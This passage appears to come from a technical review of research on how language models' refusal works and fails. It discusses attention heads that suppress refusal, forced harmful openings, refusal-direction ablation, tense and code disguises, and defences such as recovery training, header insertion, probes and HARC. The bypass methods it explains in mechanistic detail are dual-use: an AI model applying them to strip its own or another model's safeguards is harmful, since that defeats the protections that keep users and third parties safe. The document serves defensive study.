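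The researchers then used a tuned lens to find the layers at which the model's answer emerges. A tuned lens is a small learned translation for each layer that predicts the model's final output from that layer's activation. When the prompt required a letter, the probability of the correct one jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama, whether or not the model usually refused the question. For open questions, the probability of "I" rose gradually from layer 11 to about layer 25. In Qwen3-8B, the letter appeared between layers 22 and 25, and refusal built up from layer 16 to layer 35.

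The researchers infer that the model reaches a letter answer quickly, before a slower refusal signal can build up. The timing is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence that no refusal signal formed, because they trained a separate lens for each format. Almost every reply to the multiple-choice prompts is a letter, so a lens trained on those prompts learns to predict letters and could miss a refusal signal that later layers override.

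### Can the letter heads suppress the refusal direction?

The researchers ablated the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. This made the correct letter less likely and the refusal word slightly more likely. They connect this result to the low cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction when the prompt required a letter.

The ten letter heads cannot have lowered the cosine similarities, so something earlier in the model's computation must account for the low values. The researchers measured the similarities at layer 11, where the refusal direction was clearest, but the heads are in layers 24 to 31, and a transformer computes its layers in order. They also measured at an earlier position, the marker that ends the user's turn, which is four tokens before the model chooses its letter.

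These heads also don't seem to determine the letter, since it is mostly fixed by layer 18. They probably pass that choice on or strengthen it. The selection method favours such heads because it scores only what a head adds directly to the output, not its influence through later layers.

The study therefore found two effects, which may have different causes. When the prompt demands a letter, the refusal reading in the middle of the network is low, which could mean that the instruction suppresses the signal or that the signal never forms. Separately, late attention heads raise the scores of the letters at the output, where they compete with every other word, including the first word of a refusal.

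The evidence for the second effect is modest. Probabilities add up to one, so when the letters lose some, other words must gain. "I" gained about a third of what the correct letter lost, which is a large share for one word. But the researchers had tested whether "I" signals refusal only on open questions. In reply to a multiple-choice question, it could also begin "I think the answer is B". And with the ten heads removed, the probability of "I" was still only about 0.05. It was the same in the earlier experiment, where the prompt demanded a letter and every head was intact, so small differences between prompts apparently matter as much as these ten heads.

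In another control, removing the refusal direction while the model answered multiple-choice questions left the probability of the correct letter almost unchanged. This is weak evidence that the refusal signal had not been lowering that probability. A refusal already had a probability below 1%, so removing the direction could have added almost nothing to the probability of the correct letter. Comparing logits would be a better test, because they can still change when a probability is close to zero.

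The causal result also did not hold in Qwen3-8B. Ablation affected the letter much less there, and the refusal word stayed close to zero. The refusal word did not return under a system prompt that demanded a letter either. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to Llama.

### Heads that write against refusal

Neither study measured whether its heads write for or against refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, did so in reasoning models. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the activation at the last layer, then applied it to each head's output:

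score = w·o + b,

where o is what the head alone adds to the residual stream, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal reading stayed high through most of the chain of thought, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end it. At those tokens a small number of heads, scattered over the deeper layers, pushed the reading down. Removing 3% of the heads brought harmful replies below 10%. For comparison, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave harmful replies to about 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench requests without any change.

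This is closer to evidence of suppression, since the researchers chose heads that lowered a probe's refusal reading, and removing them made the models safer. But a probe at the last layer reads activations that the model is about to turn into words. A head that only promotes an ordinary answer would also lower the probe's reading, without weakening any earlier refusal signal. The drop in the reading also depended on the text the model had written. When the researchers cut the chain of thought short, the drop was smaller and refusals became more common.

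*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found opposition even nearer the output in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Most of its layers are mixture-of-experts layers, which have many small networks, called experts, in place of one MLP and use only a few of them for each token. The researchers estimated how much each part of the model affected the logit of a refusal word by multiplying the part's activation by the gradient of that logit. In the last layer, the experts pushed towards refusal (+9.5) and attention pushed against it almost as strongly (−8.9).

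Halving the output of attention in the last layer made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had complied with. It caused only one refusal among 35 benign requests and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 9%. Attention in the last layer can't stop a refusal signal from forming in earlier layers, so it must either counteract refusal at the output or change what the experts in the same layer receive. The effect doesn't depend only on how strongly attention opposes refusal, because cutting attention to a quarter produced fewer new refusals (37%) and nearly doubled the perplexity.

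Kompella and Mahajan also edited the individual heads that seemed responsible, but this did not make refusals more common. Many of the replies stopped before reaching a decision, so this test was weaker than the one on the whole layer. The result still suggests that the opposition to refusal is spread over many heads, or that other heads compensate when a few are edited. In another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they again found that attention opposed refusal about as strongly as the experts promoted it. Strengthening the experts in that model raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, before the text became incoherent.

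Attention partly works against refusal even when the prompt does not favour an answer. Weng and colleagues added up how far each layer's attention moved chat models towards or away from refusing words on plain harmful requests, compared with harmless ones. The movements away totalled 1.2 times the movements towards. For MLPs, the movements away totalled about a third of the movements towards. To show that an affirmative opening or a required format defeats refusal through such heads, researchers would therefore have to find that the heads push harder against refusal when the opening or format is present.

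### Do the labels hold for other prompts and models?

A head could keep the same role whatever the prompt, or its label could describe only the prompts that researchers used to find it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found some stability across plain harmful requests. They scored each head by the size of its output along the refusal direction r at the last prompt token:

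score = |o·r| / ‖r‖.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Deng and colleagues also used, two heads in layer 12 and two in layer 16 ranked near the top for all 50 requests. Removing the highest-scoring heads made harmful replies more common in four chat models. However, the score does not depend on the sign of o·r, so a head that writes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that writes strongly for it. Removing 200 of the 1,024 heads in Qwen-7B-Chat also made the model say in 46% of its replies that it did not understand the request.

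All the tested attacks that change the prompt lowered the combined score of the eight top heads in Llama-2, but the heads responsible varied between attacks. One attack almost eliminated the contribution of a head in layer 12 and increased that of another head in layer 16. This fits what Arditi and colleagues saw when a suffix drew attention away from the harmful request.

The two studies of Llama-2 agree only roughly on where the important heads are. Deng and colleagues found them mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27, while Huang and colleagues report that earlier work placed safety heads mostly in the early layers. Some disagreement is expected, because the heads that help recognise harm, those that write along the refusal direction and those that are necessary for refusal may not be the same.

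Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, found heads with a similar effect to the continuation heads, but used prompts with no cue to continue. They studied harmful requests that models refuse in the present tense but answer in the past tense. They traced which connections between components mattered for these requests, and kept the heads that did not appear when the model refused in both tenses. Zeroing these heads lowered the rate of harmful answers from 42% to 29% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 4 to 10 percentage points in three other models. Zeroing random heads lowered it by only about 1 or 2 points.

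These heads would count as continuation heads by Deng and colleagues' rule, although a change of tense has no obvious connection to continuing a text. Removing them also made Llama refuse more harmless requests that look harmful, 34.7% instead of 28.9%, and the other three models refused slightly more of them too. So at least some of these heads may hold back refusal more generally.

Training can also change how much refusal depends on a few heads. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on refusals while randomly switching off half the heads. Afterwards, harmful replies increased much more slowly as they removed the top-scoring heads.

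## Can refusal be made to last beyond the first words?

A method that makes a model refuse late in a reply may also show what the original model lacked at that point. Methods that leave the weights unchanged are better evidence of this than retraining, because training can create a new mechanism for refusal instead of repairing the old one.

### Training a model to turn back

In 2024, Qi and colleagues built training examples of a kind that ordinary safety training hardly ever contains. Each has a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

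α · E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where π is the probability the model gives to a text, and y′ is the original model's own answer to a harmless request x′. The second term preserves the model's harmless behaviour. They set α to 0.2. In half of the cases k was zero, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. An ordinary chat model gives a refusal a very low probability after a harmful opening, so the first term pushes hardest exactly where earlier training had provided almost no push.

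The researchers used 256 such examples. Afterwards, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens of harmful answers, and most forced openings stopped working. The rate of harmful output fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five forced tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. Adversarial suffixes still worked on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the protection.

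All the forced openings in that test were within the range of lengths used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tried much longer ones. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a Gemma-2-9B model with this kind of recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The effect of the training therefore extends past the trained range, though it is weaker there. Only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after 100 forced tokens from 90% to 10%.

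Recovery training provides little evidence about what the original model was missing. It makes refusal words likely at positions where they had been very unlikely, which could work whether the refusal signal there had been weak, outweighed or unused.

### Starting the model's turn again

Any-Depth Alignment needs no retraining. It relies mainly on the assistant header, the template tokens that open the model's turn. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the header in the middle of the reply, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues.

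A second version replaces the short continuation with a linear probe that classifies the text as harmful or benign from the activation at the inserted header. The table shows how often, in percent, Gemma-2-9B refused or the probe stopped the reply after a forced opening of 500 tokens.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
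| Recovery training | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Header inserted | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Probe at the inserted header | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Without a remedy, 25 forced tokens were enough to lower refusal rates on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens, but inserting the header raised the rate to over 95%, even after 500 forced tokens. The probe stayed near 100% in all the open models at every length up to 2,500 tokens.

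With causal attention, an inserted header cannot change activations at earlier positions, so everything the model needed to recognise the harm at the header was already available from the request and the reply so far. The model could have used the same activations when predicting the next ordinary token of the reply, but without the header it continued the harmful answer.

The probes support this reading. They separated harmful from benign replies with over 99.5% accuracy at the inserted header, but did clearly worse at the last generated token. Inserting a single token from the header was enough, while inserting a line break was much less effective. Safety training has taught models to decide at the header whether to refuse, so it makes sense that the relevant information comes together there.

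Zhang and colleagues also tracked features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 through one harmful reply. The features were almost inactive during the harmful text and became strongly active at the inserted header. This is slight evidence that the refusal signal is weak at response positions, rather than strong but outweighed. However, it comes from a single prompt, and the researchers found the features with tools trained on the base model, not the chat model. It also doesn't show whether the opening suppressed the signal or the signal never reached those positions.

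However, refusals after the header is inserted don't on their own prove bypass, because inserting it changes more than one thing. In the toy calculation m = g·s − p, it probably raises g, the use of the refusal signal, because the model is back at the point where it normally either refuses or starts to answer. It should also lower p, the pull towards continuing, because it interrupts the sentence. The signal s may rise too, because it can now reflect a long harmful answer as well as the request. This should help most when the request disguises its purpose.

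The probe's accuracy may also come partly from recognising who wrote a text. Its harmful training texts came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, while the benign ones came from public collections of conversations. The same GPT model also wrote the forced openings in the test. But recognising the writer alone could not explain the probe's results on replies that Gemma wrote itself. There, the probe cut the success rate of attacks that change the prompt from over 50% to 2% and flagged hardly any of Gemma's ordinary answers.

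A check with the probe takes only about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is. On the safe questions in XSTest, inserting the header flagged 6.2% of Gemma's replies and the probe flagged 0.4%. These figures seem to leave out Gemma's own refusals, since it already refuses 14% of these questions without the checks. Some harmful text can reach the user before the next check, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checks off.

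### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

If models recognise harm while they write but don't act on it, training could try to make recognition lead to refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC for this purpose, after finding that some attacks leave one of the two signals high and the other low. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and p_ref the similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the template token after it. For a harmful request, the loss is

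L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

with m = 0.5. Each term falls to zero once its similarity reaches 0.5. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalises any positive similarity. The same formulas apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using the directions computed there. The full objective is

λ₁·L_prompt + λ₂·L_response + λ₃·L_KL + λ₄·L_refusal,

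where L_KL keeps the model's outputs on harmless requests close to the original ones and L_refusal trains it to write refusals of harmful requests.

These formulas raise both similarities on harmful requests and lower both on harmless ones, but they don't make one direction depend on the other. Any link between the two directions therefore develops indirectly over many updates, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge.

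HARC was compared with six baselines: the unchanged model, fine-tuning on refusals, preference training (DPO), two methods that reshape activations on harmful inputs (Circuit Breakers and RepBend), and CAST, which adds a refusal vector only under certain conditions. The table gives the average success rate across four attacks and the refusal rate on safe XSTest questions, both in percent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, safe refused | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, safe refused |
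|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| CAST | 35.5 | 28.3 | 58.9 | 12.6 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 |

HARC did not have the lowest attack success rate in either model, but the methods that beat it refused far more safe questions. HARC also kept average scores on five tests of general ability at the level of the unchanged models. The comparison with fine-tuning on refusals comes closest to isolating the effect of the new loss, because both methods used the same data. But that baseline also lacked the KL term, which HARC weights most heavily and which could explain much of the difference in refusals of safe questions.

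All four attacks work through the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether HARC resists forced openings, which is where the response part of the loss should help. Training HARC on only prompt positions or only response positions reduced the average attack success rate about as much as the full method did. The full method's clearest advantage was that it refused fewer safe questions.

The harmfulness and refusal directions became much more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. Activations on persona prompts and reworded requests moved closer to those on plain harmful requests. The training aimed for both changes, so they confirm that it worked, but they don't show that a missing link caused the original failures.

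After HARC training, requests disguised as code still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen, and their activations stayed close to those of harmless requests. The training could amplify a harm signal but did little where that signal was almost absent. At least for these requests, part of the original problem was that the models didn't recognize the harm. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was also enough to remove the protection.

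### Does protection against ablation help with forced openings?

Ablating a model's refusal direction and forcing the first words of its answer both make it comply. If both work by disabling the same mechanism, training a model to resist one should help it resist the other. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide data on this in *INSEP*, though their goal was to protect open-weight models against ablation.

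INSEP trains the model so that comparing average activations on harmful and benign requests no longer gives a useful refusal direction. At each layer, let q be the component of the activation along the estimated direction. The method reduces

d = (mean of q on harmful − mean of q on benign)² / (variance on harmful + variance on benign).

Shrinking all the activations would not change d, so the model cannot lower d that way. Three further terms train the model to keep its original refusals, keep its original answers to benign requests, and refuse after an affirmative opening drawn from a pool of 86, none of which were used in the tests.

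The table shows average harm scores, from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-7B after three forms of ablation and after forced openings. The affine form sets the component to a reference value instead of zero, and the optimised form searches automatically for the most effective settings. The table also includes two earlier defences, LAT, which trains a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its activations, and ART, which trains it to refuse even when the refusal direction is missing.

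| Model | Ablation | Affine ablation | Optimised ablation | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| INSEP without the forced-opening term | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| INSEP without the separability term | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Training against either attack seems to give some protection against the other. When the model was trained on forced openings without the separability term, harm after ordinary ablation fell from 0.80 to 0.38. Without the forced-opening term, harm after forced openings fell from 0.10 to 0.06, though it had little room to fall. The shared benefit may come from the terms for ordinary refusals and answers, because both versions kept them and Brugere and colleagues did not report a version that dropped both protective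 terms.

The two earlier defences show that protecting a model against one attack may not protect it against another. LAT almost eliminated harm after forced openings but did little against ordinary ablation and nothing against the optimised form. ART greatly reduced harm after ordinary ablation, but harm after forced openings tripled, even though its training includes harmful openings. Incoherent replies can also lower harm scores, but about 13% of LAT's replies were incoherent, which is too few to explain its near-zero score after forced openings.

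So the two interventions probably don't defeat refusal in exactly the same way. This may be because ablation removes the direction at every position, while a forced opening leaves the prompt positions unchanged. A model trained with a method like LAT might learn to use the refusal direction to stop complying after a harmful opening, in which case ablation would remove that ability. Testing this would require combining ablation with a forced opening in the same run.

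INSEP training also changes the refusal mechanism itself. In Llama-3.2-1B, the usual refusal direction separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly before training (AUROC 0.997) and no better than chance afterwards (0.488). Another linear direction still separated them after training (0.999), but removing it did not stop the model from refusing. The trained model evidently refuses by some means that neither direction captures, so its resistance to forced openings is poor evidence of how such openings affect an ordinary chat model.

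How often models refused benign requests after training varied. Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4%, up from 5.1% before training, but Phi-4 refused about 22%. INSEP gave almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

### Deciding before answering

Another approach leaves the start of a reply with the most influence and puts an explicit decision there. In ShallowDefend, for example, the model assesses the request and decides before it answers. Ma and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning on conversations that spread a harmful purpose over several turns. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and an answer follows, and 0 otherwise.

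On five multi-turn benchmarks, this raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. Asking for the format without training achieved 66.3% and 71.8%. Training Llama without the decision line was much less effective, and on attacks written by people the model did worse than with no defence. Leaving out the assessment had a smaller effect. Refusals of safe XSTest questions also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen.

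In tests on 104 harmful conversations, the researchers forced the decision to be "comply". Untrained models became much less safe, but trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones, so training had changed the answer as well as the decision label before it.

The other test forced the decision to be "refuse" and then forced the first tokens of a harmful answer. In the untrained models, a handful of these tokens removed most of the safety that the decision had provided. The written decision came just before the harmful tokens, where every later position could attend to it, so a refusal signal failing to reach the response cannot fully explain the result. Either the most recent text influences the model more than the written decision does, or the model makes little use of that decision. Training slowed the loss of safety considerably in Llama but only slightly in Qwen, so the method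 mostly changes when the model decides whether to refuse and does not make refusal last through a long harmful answer.

### When the model reasons first

In reasoning models, refusal can weaken or recover during the chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* measured how much the chain of thought protects a refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Steering against refusal turned 39% of refusals into compliance with the original chain of thought in place and 70% with it deleted. This rose to 94% when the model rewrote the chain of thought under steering. The rewritten text kept 48% of this effect after steering stopped. A chain of thought can therefore work much like the first words of a response, keeping the model on whichever course the text has taken, refusal or compliance.

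*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) looked for the sentence in a chain of thought at which the model settles on refusing or complying. The researchers cut the chain after each sentence, had the model finish it ten times, and measured how harmful the answers were. They chose requests for which harmfulness varied a lot between chains of thought but hardly at all between answers that followed the same chain. For such requests, the model has in effect decided before it starts its answer. Because the researchers selected requests with this pattern, their results show that it occurs but not how common it is.

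Longer reasoning does not always make a model more likely to refuse. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the refusal signal is weaker on harmful requests after long reasoning and hardly changes on harmless ones. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found a drop only at the end of the chain of thought. The difference may come from what the reasoning was about, since a chain of thought that discusses the request keeps giving the model reasons to refuse.

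Any-Depth Alignment shows how much a late refusal depends on earlier training. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with weaker safety training, the probe at the inserted header detected nearly all harmful replies, as it did in the other models, but inserting the header was less reliable at making this model refuse. Restarting the turn gives a model another chance to refuse, and this one often doesn't, probably because its training never firmly linked recognising harm to refusing.
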